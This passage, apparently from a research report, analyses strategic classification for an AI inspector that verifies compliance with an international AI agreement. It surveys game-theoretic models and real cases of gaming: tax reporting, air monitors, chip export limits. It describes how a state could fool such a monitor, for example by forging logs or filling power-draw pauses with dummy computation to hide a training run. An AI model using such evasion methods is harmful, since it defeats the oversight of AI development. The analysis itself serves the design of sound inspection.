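A state can extend its reach by subsidising forgery, even if it values a pass no more highly than before. If the subsidy cuts its operators' cost per faked point to a quarter, the effect is the same as raising the gain from 2 to 8.

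Jury can do badly even when it knows the true figures. With a gain of 6, every operator above 4 passes even at the highest possible threshold, 10. With a gain of 10, every operator above 0 passes at that threshold, so Jury can only choose between passing nearly everyone and failing everyone. A government set on a forbidden AI project could plausibly gain that much. The inspector would then need features that are hard even for a state to fake.

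Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, studied a Jury that must commit to one linear classifier without ever observing how people respond. They proved that for any two different cost functions of a common type, however close, there is a population on which a classifier that is perfect under either cost does no better than random guessing under the other. They constructed this population adversarially, so the result describes the worst case.

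They also worked out a milder case, with two bell-shaped groups of equal size. Their formula implies that if the best classifier is right 98 per cent of the time, misjudging the parties' reach by a tenth of the distance from a group's centre to the boundary lowers accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. Misjudging it by the whole distance lowers accuracy to 75 per cent. Small errors therefore do little harm in simple cases, but they can add up when a classifier uses many features, as an AI inspector does. Errors about the features that are easiest to change are the most dangerous, because parties change those features the most.

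Assuming that forgery is easier than it probably is can cause a classifier to fail compliant operators, whereas similar caution in Maschler's inspection game led only to a few unnecessary visits. If Jury sets the threshold at 9 to allow for a gain of 4 and the actual gain is 2, only operators above 7 pass, and a fifth of all operators comply but fail. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld argue more generally that some honest parties need to move to get the right verdict, and that a rule that overestimates how far everyone can move wrongly rejects them.

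Their remedy is to list all the plausible costs and choose the classifier with the best worst-case result. If Jury knows only that the gain lies between 2 and 6, the best threshold is 9. At a gain of 2 it fails the complying operators between 5 and 7, and at a gain of 6 it passes the violators between 3 and 5, so at most 20 per cent of the verdicts are wrong. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* tested a similar remedy on artificial data, with a Jury whose estimate of the cost of disguise was four times the true cost. Accuracy was 74 per cent when Jury trusted the estimate, 91 per cent when it planned for a range of costs, and 100 per cent when it used the true cost. Other work, beginning with *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), lets Jury learn from how parties respond over many rounds.

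Planning for a range does not solve the problem when parties differ. Suppose a violator has an honest score of 4 and values a pass at 6, while a complying operator has an honest score of 6 and values a pass at 2. To pass, the violator will raise its score to anything below 10, and the complying operator to anything below 8. The threshold would therefore have to be at least 10 to exclude the violator and below 8 to admit the complying operator. Even if Jury knows both gains exactly, no threshold classifies both parties correctly unless Jury can also tell which is which. This seems to me the most likely way for the threshold theorem to fail between states, since the government most tempted to cheat would also do the most to hide it.

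The rule itself can also change costs. *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (Sommer, Hikri and colleagues, 2025) models sellers who supply whatever features a classifier rewards, as tutoring firms do for university entrance tests. The sellers set prices to earn as much as possible, and those prices adjust to counter a higher threshold, which limits its effect. If the undeserving hold most of the money, prices settle at a level they can afford and accuracy falls. The pricing results apply only loosely to a government that forges its own records, since it doesn't buy them in a market. But it is still true that once a particular inspector decides who passes, someone has an incentive to develop cheaper ways past it.

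A Jury that foresees how its choices will change the cost of gaming can sometimes use this to its advantage. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) simulated two rounds of university admissions in which the weights used in the first round affected the cost of gaming in the second. Per 100 applicants, a classifier that planned for this effect made 26.8 errors in the first round and 7.4 in the second, while one that ignored it made 25.9 and 23.7. The planning classifier made slightly more errors at first because it used weights that would make later gaming more costly. It could do this because the simulation gave it a correct description of how its choices would limit future costs.

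An inspecting side would have no such description of a rival's research into forgery. In the terms of the 2016 model, the cost is the minimum of a set of functions, and each newly invented method adds a function to that set. Jury cannot set a threshold for a method it does not know about. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's worst-case guarantee holds even if costs change over time, but only while the true cost stays within the range Jury planned for, and an inspecting side might not notice when the cost leaves that range.

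## Honest parties' costs and the choice between disguise and compliance, 2018 to 2026

In the running example, the error-free threshold of 7 means that some complying operators must fake points to get the correct verdict. An operator with an honest score of 5.5 already keeps the rule, but it must fake 1.5 points, at a cost of 1.5, to pass the inspection. This cost does not affect Jury's payoff in the 2016 model, which depends only on the number of wrong verdicts.

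### The price of a stricter threshold

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, introduced a measure of what deserving parties pay, which they call social burden. For each party that deserves to pass, they take the lowest cost of reaching any features that the classifier *f* accepts, and they average this over all such parties:

*B*(*f*) = E[min *c*(*x*, *x′*) | the party with features *x* deserves to pass],

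where the minimum runs over all the features *x′* that *f* accepts. The average includes deserving parties that would rather fail than pay. For them, as Milli and colleagues explain in an earlier draft, the figure is the hypothetical cost that keeps them out.

If honest scores in the running example range evenly from 0 to 10, a threshold *t* of 5 or more has a social burden of (*t* − 5)²/10.

| Threshold | Wrong verdicts | Social burden |
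|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20%, all violators that pass | 0 |
| 6 | 10%, all violators that pass | 0.1 |
| 7 | none | 0.4 |
| 8 | 10%, all complying operators that fail | 0.9 |
| 9 | 20%, all complying operators that fail | 1.6 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 halves the errors and adds 0.1 to the burden. Raising it from 6 to 7 removes the remaining errors but adds 0.3 to the burden. Above 7, both the errors and the burden increase.

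Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off is unavoidable for a broad class of costs. They assume that it costs a party more to look much more deserving than to look slightly more deserving, and nothing to look less so. As in the 2016 theorem, a threshold is then enough, here on the likelihood that a party deserves to pass. If nobody games, the best threshold is a likelihood of one half. When people do game, a threshold below one half only admits more parties that probably don't deserve it, so greater accuracy requires a higher one. A higher threshold makes passing cheaper for nobody and more expensive for some deserving parties. Any gain in accuracy over the naive threshold, the one that ignores gaming, therefore increases the burden. (The running example does not strictly meet their conditions, because compliance there is impossible up to 5 and certain above it, but the table shows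 the same pattern.)

They suggest that most institutions should choose a threshold between the naive one and the most accurate one. They also show that if neither side can commit, a range of thresholds can be in equilibrium, with the most accurate one at the top. In the running example, the range is 6 to 7. At 6, every operator between 4 and 6 shows a score of exactly 6. Half of them comply, so the inspector would gain nothing by rejecting them all.

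They also favor a compromise because people learn to game a rule gradually. They mention romance novelists who traded tips in private chat groups about gaming Amazon's recommendations. An institution could start near the naive threshold and raise it as knowledge spreads. This argument is weak when the inspected party studied the inspector's weights before it signed anything.

Social burden matters for a different reason in an agreement between states than in credit scoring. Few borrowers can avoid being scored, but a state can decline to join if it expects that getting a correct verdict will be very burdensome.

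A more basic difficulty is that the 2016 model assumes complying parties will fake their records whenever doing so benefits them, and its error-free threshold works only if they do. Opening a second credit card is legal, but doctoring records would probably breach the agreement the inspector enforces. If complying operators refuse to fake anything, violators between 3 and 5 still pass at a threshold of 5, and complying operators between 5 and 7 fail at a threshold of 7. Every threshold from 5 to 7 gives a wrong verdict to a fifth of all operators, so raising it within that range only replaces missed violations with false alarms.

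### When some parties forge more cheaply

Milli and colleagues also asked who bears the burden, using 301,536 US credit scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where lenders typically require 58 for a loan at the best rates. Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Milli and colleagues then assumed that each extra point costs a borrower the same amount and calculated the burden on each group at every threshold. The gap between the groups widened as the threshold rose, and widened faster when points cost more.

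The scores and repayment records were real, but the costs of raising a score were assumed, and nobody observed a borrower incurring them. The new empirical finding is the difference in scores. Given that difference, one of the paper's theorems already implies that the gap must widen under such costs.

Unequal costs have a similar effect even if the groups have identical scores. If every change costs one group twice as much, that group's burden doubles, for example from 0.4 to 0.8 at a threshold of 7.

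Unequal costs of faking also determine who gets the wrong verdict. Suppose two groups of operators both value a pass at 2, but each faked point costs skilled forgers 1 and clumsy forgers 2. The threshold that avoids errors is 7 for the skilled group and 6 for the clumsy one. At a compromise of 6.5, skilled violators with honest scores above 4.5 pass, while compliant clumsy operators with honest scores of 5.5 or less fail.

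Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, proved that an institution's best single threshold lies between the two groups' ideal thresholds, however it weighs the two kinds of error. At that threshold, it wrongly accepts only members of the low-cost group and wrongly rejects only members of the high-cost group. The proof assumes that the standard for deserving a pass is the same for both groups or looser for the high-cost group. A version of the result holds for several features when costs are linear.

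In an agreement on AI, the skilled forgers would probably be the states with the largest intelligence services. The institution in this model has to apply one rule to everybody, as a lender must when the groups are races. An inspector, however, knows whose records it is reading, so the parties could in principle agree on different thresholds for different states. But they would first have to agree on which of them forges best, and a government seems unlikely to accept a stricter test on those grounds.

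Subsidising the disadvantaged group, which pays more to change its features, can leave it worse off. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the institution pays about 44 per cent of this group's expenses and then raises its threshold from 0.398 to 0.546 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then wrongly rejects some of the group's members, all of whom it judged correctly without the subsidy. Those who change their features to pass spend more than they did before, despite the help. The other group is also worse off, so only the institution gains. In some cases, the institution and both groups would all prefer that nobody could alter any features. For an inspector, the equivalent would be records that neither honest nor dishonest parties can edit.

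### The violation as a choice

All these results assume that who deserves to pass is fixed in advance. That may hold for a spammer or a loan applicant over the few weeks that matter, but a state can study the inspector and then decide whether to violate. Inspection games include this decision but leave out disguise, although an inspected party chooses both.

Suppose an operator's records would score 6 if it complied and 4 if it violated. As before, passing is worth 2 and each faked point costs 1. The violation itself is worth *G*, and the inspector sets its threshold at 5.5. The operator has three sensible options:

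- It can comply and pass, for a payoff of 2.
- It can violate openly and fail, for a payoff of *G*.
- It can violate, fake 1.5 points and pass, for a payoff of *G* + 0.5.

The operator complies if *G* is less than 1.5. If it had to violate, it would fake the 1.5 points and pass, and only a threshold of 6 or more would stop it. A looser rule can therefore be enough when the party can still choose to comply, and here that rule puts no burden on a party that complies.

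More generally, compliance is best if the violation is worth less than a pass and less than the disguise would cost. Both conditions could fail for a government that wants a forbidden AI project badly enough. If *G* were 3, the operator would violate at any threshold, and the threshold would affect only whether the operator hid the violation.

### Effort that forgery cannot replace

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out when an evaluator who sees people's features but not their effort can get them to put that effort into one activity rather than another. In their model, a person divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions, each of which raises one or more features. The evaluator, like a real inspector who reads many kinds of record, combines these features into a score, which the person tries to maximize.

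Their main example is a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark, while an hour of studying adds 2 to both. If only the test counted, the student would cheat. If both marks count equally and returns don't diminish, an hour of studying is worth 4 points and an hour of cheating or copying only 3, so the student studies.

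Now suppose that an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each mark. The student can get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, with 20 minutes to spare, so the student will not study under any grading scheme that rewards higher marks.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such substitutes are the only obstacle. For a given action, let *κ* be the smallest total effort, over any mix of actions, that raises every feature at least as much as one unit of that action does. It is never more than 1, since an action can always replace itself. If *κ* is less than 1, no rule that rewards higher features can induce the action. If *κ* equals 1, a weighted sum of the features can. The proof of the second case uses linear programming duality to show that, when no substitute takes less effort, there are weights at which no other action raises the score more per unit of effort.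 The right weights depend on the person's effort budget and on how quickly returns diminish, but *κ* does not.

This is a reason for an inspector to read several kinds of record that compliance produces together but a forger must fake separately. Suppose faking each kind takes a quarter of the effort of complying. Faking three kinds then takes only 0.75 times the effort of complying, so no rule that reads just those three induces compliance. With five kinds, the forger needs 1.25 times that effort, and some rule that reads all five does induce compliance.

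The argument is weaker if a state can write one program that generates a complete and consistent set of false logs, because faking a sixth kind of record would then take little extra work. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that the evaluator knows how every action, including those it wants to discourage, affects every feature. This assumption fails when the method of forgery is secret.

Their student always wants a higher score, whereas an inspected party only needs to pass. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) adapts the approach to pass-or-fail rules. In that model, people put in enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability, and they may not fully know the classifier or how the features affect one another.

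### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Evaluators often don't know which activities lead to real improvement. An employer may start rewarding open-source contributions after noticing that good programmers make them. The employer's data could look the same whether contributing makes people better programmers or good programmers just contribute more. In the first case, the reward will lead applicants to improve, while in the second they will spend time on contributions without getting better at the job.

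Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turned this into a definition. They treat a party's response to a rule as an intervention that sets some of the party's features to new values. The response is improvement only if it also changes the true label for the better. They count a rule as encouraging improvement if it raises the true label on average across the population. An average is a poor guide when there are only a few inspected parties, since one state's compliance does not make up for another's hidden project.

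They then proved that anyone who can reliably design rules that encourage improvement can also work out what causes what. Suppose two quantities, A and B, are directly related, but nobody knows which causes the other. The designer is then asked for a rule that improves B when people can change A effortlessly but can't change anything else directly. The designer will find one if A causes B, but must report failure if B causes A, because changing A then does nothing to B. The answer reveals the direction, and one such question per related pair is enough to map all the causes. Statistics on how people behave when left alone generally can't show which quantity causes the other. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average, which holds for many standard models but not all.

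Miller and colleagues stress that good incentives are still possible, because causal questions often have answers. But a designer who ignores those questions is unlikely to succeed. Miller and colleagues prove a similar result about the costs that the social burden theorem assumes, so building such a cost function from data also requires knowing what causes what.

Engineers already know much of the causal structure of a data centre, for example that a training run raises the electricity bill. The harder problem with an AI inspector is that no engineer chooses its features one by one. A neural network trained on past records will use whatever features separated compliant cases from violations in those records, even those a violator could easily have changed.

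A rule based only on an effect of good conduct, and not on its causes, can still encourage real improvement. This matters because nearly everything an inspector reads, such as logs and power readings, is an effect of what an operator did. Miller and colleagues give an example in which changing the cause along with the effect costs people less than changing the effect alone. With one choice of numbers that fits their formula, raising the effect by one point on its own costs 0.625, while raising it by one point and the cause by half a point costs 0.5, so people improve the cause too. An inspector can rely on an effect in the same way if producing it honestly costs less than faking it.

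### Models in which parties can do both

Several later papers let each party choose between gaming and improvement. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) uses a linear model in which some features reflect real quality, others are open to gaming, and all parties face the same costs. A party that needs a higher score raises whichever feature adds the most to it per unit of cost. If that feature reflects real quality, the institution can publish the true standard, and the parties that respond will improve.

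If a dollar spent on forged logs raises the score more than a dollar spent on real safeguards, every party that responds will forge. A higher threshold can still classify everyone correctly, as in the 2016 model, but it leaves some parties that could have improved with no reason to do so. Ahmadi and colleagues show that finding the rule that passes the most deserving parties and no undeserving ones is NP-hard in this linear model. They give a fast method for cases where the institution picks from a limited list of acceptable criteria, much as a treaty might list several ways of proving compliance. The problem becomes hard again if the institution tolerates a certain number of wrongful passes.

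Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, added uncertainty about whether an action will work. Improvement costs more than manipulation in their model but tends to raise the score further, and neither has a guaranteed effect. The parties' behaviour follows one of three patterns:

- If improvement is cheap, parties some way below the threshold improve and those just below it manipulate.
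- At a moderate cost, parties far below the threshold manipulate, those nearer to it improve, and those just below it manipulate.
- If improvement is expensive, every party that acts manipulates.

In all three patterns, parties just below the threshold manipulate because a small boost will probably get them over it, while parties at the very bottom may do nothing.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh then compared an institution that anticipates all this with one that does not. Under a fairly long list of assumptions about how scores and boosts vary, the anticipating institution sets a higher threshold. Fewer undeserving parties get in by manipulation, and if improvement is easy enough, more parties improve. The number of deserving parties that manipulate also rises, which is the burden that Milli and colleagues described.

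For an inspected party, "improvement" means giving up the violation and losing whatever it hoped to gain from the forbidden project. A government with a great deal to gain would probably lose so much by improving that a stricter threshold would produce no extra compliance. A copy of the inspector would make compliance even less likely. Parties in the model sometimes improve because manipulation might not work, but a party with a copy can test its forgeries privately and avoid that risk.

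Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) offer a more optimistic model in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*. They assume the relationship between features and quality stays the same after people respond, so anyone who acquires a better candidate's features becomes as likely to be qualified as that candidate. With a single feature, the most accurate threshold then lies between the naive one and the 2016 model's. The 2016 threshold is higher to guard against pure gaming, but in this model some of the people who change their features really improve.

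This assumption is plausible for coursework or job training but not for documents. Even if 90 per cent of the honest logs with certain features came from compliant operators, doctoring a log to show those features does not make it 90 per cent likely that its operator complied. The result of Shrivastava and colleagues would apply to an inspector only if parties could not change the features the inspector checks without changing their conduct.

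### Two rules for a data centre

Suppose an agreement caps the computing an operator may use to train any one model. An inspector could look for evidence that a forbidden run must produce, or for evidence that only tends to accompany one.

A large training run unavoidably leaves evidence in a site's electricity use, because chips can't perform the enormous number of calculations it needs without drawing power and giving off heat. If the inspector knows the type of chip and has a meter that the operator can't alter, it can estimate the most computing the site could have done. To stay within a limit on total electricity, an operator with a forbidden run would have to give up other work, which costs money, or move the run to a site that the inspector doesn't know about. But serving a popular model to users also takes a lot of power, so the inspector can't tell from the meter alone what the computing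 was for, and a limit low enough to prevent a forbidden run might also prevent legitimate business.

The rhythm of a site's power draw is a correlate of training. During training, thousands of chips often calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, so the power draw rises and falls in a regular pattern. An AI inspector trained on old records could easily learn to recognise this pattern, and might be very accurate on those records, because the operators in them had no reason to hide it. But an operator that knew the inspector relied on this pattern could fill the pauses with pointless calculations and carry on training the same model. Some honest operators might also smooth out their power draw to protect the electricity grid, so a smooth pattern would not prove deceit. The pointless calculations use extra electricity, though, which would make a limit on the site's total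 consumption harder to meet.

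## How people, firms and governments responded to rules they knew

Most of these models assume that each party gives an exact best response. Researchers have measured how people, firms and local governments responded when they knew how they would be judged. The evidence, from tax, credit, air quality, financial reporting and export controls, supports some of the models' assumptions much better than others.

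### Tax notices in Ecuador

A company in Ecuador pays tax on its profit, which is its reported revenue minus its reported costs. The tax authority can make its own estimate of a company's revenue from the purchases that customers declare, credit card sales, customs data and bank records. It made little use of this information until 2011 and 2012, when it emailed almost 8,000 notices to companies whose reported revenue fell short of its estimate, asking them to amend their returns. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied the companies' response in *Dodging the Taxman*.

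The returns were for past years, so the companies could no longer change what they had bought or sold, only what they reported. In notices about 2008, the authority said it had found additional revenue, but not how much. In notices about 2009 and 2010, it gave its figure.

Most companies did nothing. Only 19 per cent amended their returns in the first round, 11 per cent in the second and 16 per cent in the third. Some of the emails never arrived, but Carrillo and colleagues attributed most of the inaction to weak enforcement. The authority could prosecute a company for ignoring a notice only if an official had delivered it by hand, which cost too much to do routinely.

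Companies that raised their reported revenue after seeing the authority's figure closed, on average, 93 per cent of the gap between the two. But across all three rounds, companies also added 96 cents of costs for every dollar of revenue they added. The paper's sample notice is for a company that declared $190,500 when the authority had calculated $255,300. With an average response, this company would have added about $60,000 of revenue and $58,000 of costs, raising its profit by about $2,400 and its tax by roughly $500. If it had declared the full $255,300 and left its costs unchanged, it would have owed nearly $13,800 in extra tax.

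Some of the added costs may have been real, since a company that forgot some of its sales might also have forgotten the related costs. Carrillo and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the pattern. More than a quarter of the notified companies had originally reported no revenue at all, which is hard to do by accident. The profit margin on the newly reported business was unrelated to the margin a company had reported before. Companies also tended to add costs that are hard to verify, most often under the heading "Other Administrative Costs".

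This is what the 2016 model of Hardt and colleagues predicts. The authority could check one of the two numbers that determine the tax, so companies corrected that number and changed the other. But in the model, a party that fails automatically loses 2, whereas a company that the Ecuadorian authority caught under-reporting could usually ignore the notice and lose nothing. In the deterrence condition from inspection games, *L* was close to zero for these companies, so a high detection rate did little to deter them. An AI inspector that correctly flags a powerful state could have the same problem.

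In the first round, companies that raised their reported revenue without knowing the authority's figure closed only 36 per cent of the gap, probably because they underestimated how much the authority knew. The comparison is imperfect, since the authority selected companies somewhat differently in that round. Still, it suggests that disclosing evidence has a drawback as well as a benefit. The authority's estimates left out most cash sales to consumers, so many companies probably owed more than the notice showed, and once they had seen the figure they knew how much they could safely leave unreported.

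### A phone app in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight describe what they believe is the first field test of a rule designed to withstand gaming. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded phone use but not the content of calls or messages. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which are common in Kenya and use the same kind of data to decide whom to lend to.

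Those lenders keep their rules secret, but secrecy has not always protected them. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of the paper, cites a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm over several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

The experiment first measured how hard each behaviour was to change. In some weeks the app offered participants a small payment, for example for each text they sent or each person they called. For every US cent offered per text, participants sent about 25 more texts a week. A cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people they called by only 0.5. The researchers also discussed with each participant how to change the different behaviours, to imitate what people would learn over a longer period.

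They then built two rules to predict a person's income from phone use. The standard rule was a linear formula fitted to data from the weeks without incentives. The robust rule accounted for how people would respond, using a model in which the cost of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change. If a rule pays *β* per action and the cost parameter is *c*, a person's best response is to change that behaviour by *β*/*c*.

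The standard rule deducted 0.395 cents for every text a person sent, because high earners sent fewer. With a cost parameter of 0.035, an average person should respond by sending about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule cut the deduction to 0.107 cents, which should lead to only 3 fewer. It kept nearly the whole reward for outgoing calls, which are much harder to change. The expected response was about one extra call under either rule.

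In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (around $10) a week if it predicted that they were high earners. In other weeks, it offered rewards for seeming intelligent or for high phone activity. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the standard or the robust rule, and either hid the rule or disclosed it. People who weren't shown their rule knew only what the app was predicting and that it would use their calls, texts and apps. The others saw the formula in plain language, with sliders for calculating their reward.

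Across all three targets, disclosure raised the standard rule's typical error by 23 per cent, from $4.00 to $4.93. The robust rule's error when disclosed was $4.31, 8 per cent above that of the hidden standard rule. These averages, from the 2020 version, were too uncertain to rule out chance, since the $0.93 increase had a standard error of $0.72. The 2025 version of Björkegren and colleagues gives much more precise estimates of the loss from disclosure, at 23 per cent for the standard rule (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and 9.3 per cent for the robust one (standard error 4.2 percentage points).

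The result supports the central idea of strategic classification, that a designer who anticipates gaming can publish a rule and lose fairly little. But using three features, the standard method explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in income and less than half a per cent of the variation in intelligence, so there was little accuracy to lose. Disclosure did more damage to the rules for phone activity, which predicted it well. The standard rule's error rose from $3.66 to $5.76, and the robust rule's from $2.97 to $4.01.

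People also made mistakes. Participants who knew the income rule made about 12 more calls a week and sent about 16 fewer texts, both of which the rule rewarded. Those who did not know it made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. They may have misjudged how high earners use their phones. These estimates are roughly as large as their standard errors, so the evidence that uninformed participants moved in the wrong direction is suggestive at best, but even the informed participants responded far less exactly than the models assume. The researchers also estimated that a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to change behaviour than one at the 10th.

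An inspecting side could hardly pay a rival state to forge records for practice, so it would have to ask experts what forgery costs. Björkegren and colleagues tried a similar approach by asking 177 people, from academics to US online workers, how costly the behaviours in their study were to change. The estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs, although respondents thought the behaviours easier to change than they were. In the online appendix to the later version, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) calculated how a rule based on survey answers would perform. For income, its predicted error after disclosure was $3.64, against $3.59 with measured costs and $3.88 for the standard rule. For intelligence, the survey brought no improvement. Unlike the people surveyed, a government's own experts on forgery might have reason to mislead.

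### Air monitors with a public calendar

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particulate pollution, the fine dust and soot in outdoor air. If a county exceeds them, its factories face stricter permits and more inspections, and its local government can lose federal money for roads. Most monitors collect particles on a filter that someone has to take to a laboratory. To save money, the EPA lets many sites measure only one day in six and publishes each year's dates in advance.

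In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite measurements to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was on average 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days, which is about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. It was flat across the five unmonitored days of each six-day cycle and dipped on the monitored day.

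The weather does not follow a six-day cycle, so the calendar is the obvious explanation, and Zou tested it. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, or around monitors for other hazardous pollutants that mostly followed the same calendar but had no legal limit to enforce. Where the EPA retired a monitor, a gap of about 2.1 per cent disappeared. Pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and hardly changed on the rest, which suggests that polluters had been cutting back for a day rather than moving their emissions to another.

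They did so mainly when the county was at risk of exceeding the annual pollution limit. The gap was more than 7 per cent when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above that limit, and close to zero when it had been far below.

Much of this timing suggests that local governments were involved. A factory would not normally know last month's readings, but the local agencies that monitor and forecast air quality do. These agencies issue public warnings on bad days, asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 warnings from 2004 to 2013 and found that agencies were 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. By this estimate, the monitoring schedule influenced only about 100 warnings, so warnings cannot explain the whole gap. Nobody observed officials asking factories to cut back, but large gaps were more common in counties with many wood product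 manufacturers, which usually have spare capacity and can shift production easily.

Maschler's inspector announces only how often it will inspect, but the EPA also announced the dates. Counties exploited the predictable schedule, though much less than the simplest models imply. A county that complied only when watched would have polluted freely on five days out of six. These counties mostly cut pollution slightly on the monitored day, presumably because cutting it further was expensive and seldom necessary. If pollution at ground level tracked the satellite data, the monitors understated the average by about 1.3 per cent, which could change whether a county met the limit only if it was already close to it.

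Zou doubts that a random schedule, the textbook remedy, would work well here, because staff need notice to prepare the filters and local polluters might learn of a schedule drawn up in advance. Measuring more often seems to help. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was less than 0.3 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although some of these sites showed a response if they were far from a monitor that ran daily. According to EPA figures from 1993, a site cost about $21,000 a year if it measured every sixth day and $41,000 if it measured daily.

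### Company reports written for machines

Investment firms have long used software to judge the tone of the annual and quarterly reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The simplest method counts negative words. Early programs often used a general-purpose list from Harvard, which suits financial text poorly because it counts words such as "tax" and "liability" as negative. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for company reports. It became a standard tool, and any company could check a draft against it.

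Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang studied the effect in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, which first appeared as a working paper in 2020. They used the commission's download records to estimate the share of each company's readers that were machines. After 2011, companies with more machine readers used fewer words from the new list relative to negative words from the Harvard list. If these companies had simply had better news, both kinds of negative word would probably have become rarer.

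The pattern was stronger among companies that needed to raise money from outside investors, and weaker among those at greater risk of being sued over what they wrote. Both differences fit the models' assumption that a party weighs a better verdict against the downsides of getting it. Managers of companies with many machine readers also sounded more positive on calls with investors, as measured by voice-analysis software.

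The study is observational and has no direct evidence that anyone used the list to edit a report. Companies with many machine readers may also differ from others in ways the comparison doesn't account for. But the timing and the contrast between the two lists are hard to explain unless some companies were avoiding particular words. The words they used instead presumably described the same events, so the change closely fits the definition of gaming.

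### Chips designed to fit under export limits

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that met two thresholds. The first was a computing-power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train AI models, met both, with a score of 4,992 and a speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

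A chip had to meet both conditions to need a licence, so Nvidia had to change only one feature. Within about a month it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its communication speed reduced to 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800, a similarly modified version of its more powerful H100. Both kept their full computing power for AI work. The slower links were a modest handicap. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, using software that let the chips keep calculating while they exchanged data.

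In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition on communication speed, so a computing score of 4,800 was enough on its own to restrict a chip's export. It also added limits based on computing power per square millimetre of chip, to stop buyers from assembling the same capacity out of many smaller chips. With these limits, the department was planning for a response it had not yet seen, as Jury does in the 2016 model.

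Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a computing score of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the revised rule would have applied to a chip of its density. The new rule did force Nvidia to cut computing power substantially, to only about 15 per cent of the H100's. But neither version of the rule limited memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, at 4 terabytes a second against 3.35. Fast memory matters a great deal when a trained model is generating text for users.

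The US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 only in April 2025. Nvidia said the requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory or communication speed. The government relented that summer, and in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department made chips of this class eligible for case-by-case review if their computing score was below 21,000 and their memory speed was below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These later changes came more from a shift in trade policy than from a new view of how to measure a chip, but by then the rule covered memory speed as well.

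Selling the A800 and the H20 was legal, and Nvidia would reasonably call it compliance. Whether it was also gaming depends on the rule's purpose. The redesigned chips met the rule's aim if that was to keep chips above a stated limit out of China. But if the rule was meant to hold back the training of advanced AI there, selling the A800 and H800 was gaming, because Nvidia had changed the measured feature and left most of the capability intact.

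The episode supports the assumption that a well-informed party will move just far enough to pass. It fits the assumption of commitment less well, because the Commerce Department kept changing its rule after seeing the response, much as one retrains a model on new data. Nvidia therefore had to weigh the gain from each redesign against the risk that the next revision would make the chip unsellable.

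### Comparing the cases

| Party | What the rule measured | Main response | Did the underlying conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in Ecuador | Revenue | Reported higher costs | No, the tax years were over |
| Phone users in Kenya | Calls and texts | Changed calls and texts, inexactly | Phone use did, but not income or intelligence |
| US counties | Pollution on known dates | Polluted less on those dates | Yes, for one day in six |
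| US companies | Words on a public list | Avoided those words | Probably not |
| Nvidia | Computing power and communication speed | Cut the feature that mattered less, then kept fast memory | Partly, more so after 2023 |

In three of the cases, a party satisfied the check and kept most of what it wanted through something the rule did not measure. Ecuadorian companies adjusted their reported costs, and US companies chose different words. Nvidia first kept computing power high in a chip with slower links, which the 2022 rule allowed, and later relied on memory speed. Kleinberg and Raghavan's advice to measure several features that are hard to fake together would have helped in Ecuador, where the authority had only partial information on costs. The advice is harder to follow when nobody knows in advance which feature will matter, as with chip memory.

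Only the American counties behaved differently because they knew when someone was watching. They really did cut pollution at those times, so even a perfectly accurate monitor would have given a misleading average. An AI inspector would have the same problem if people could predict which records it would check.

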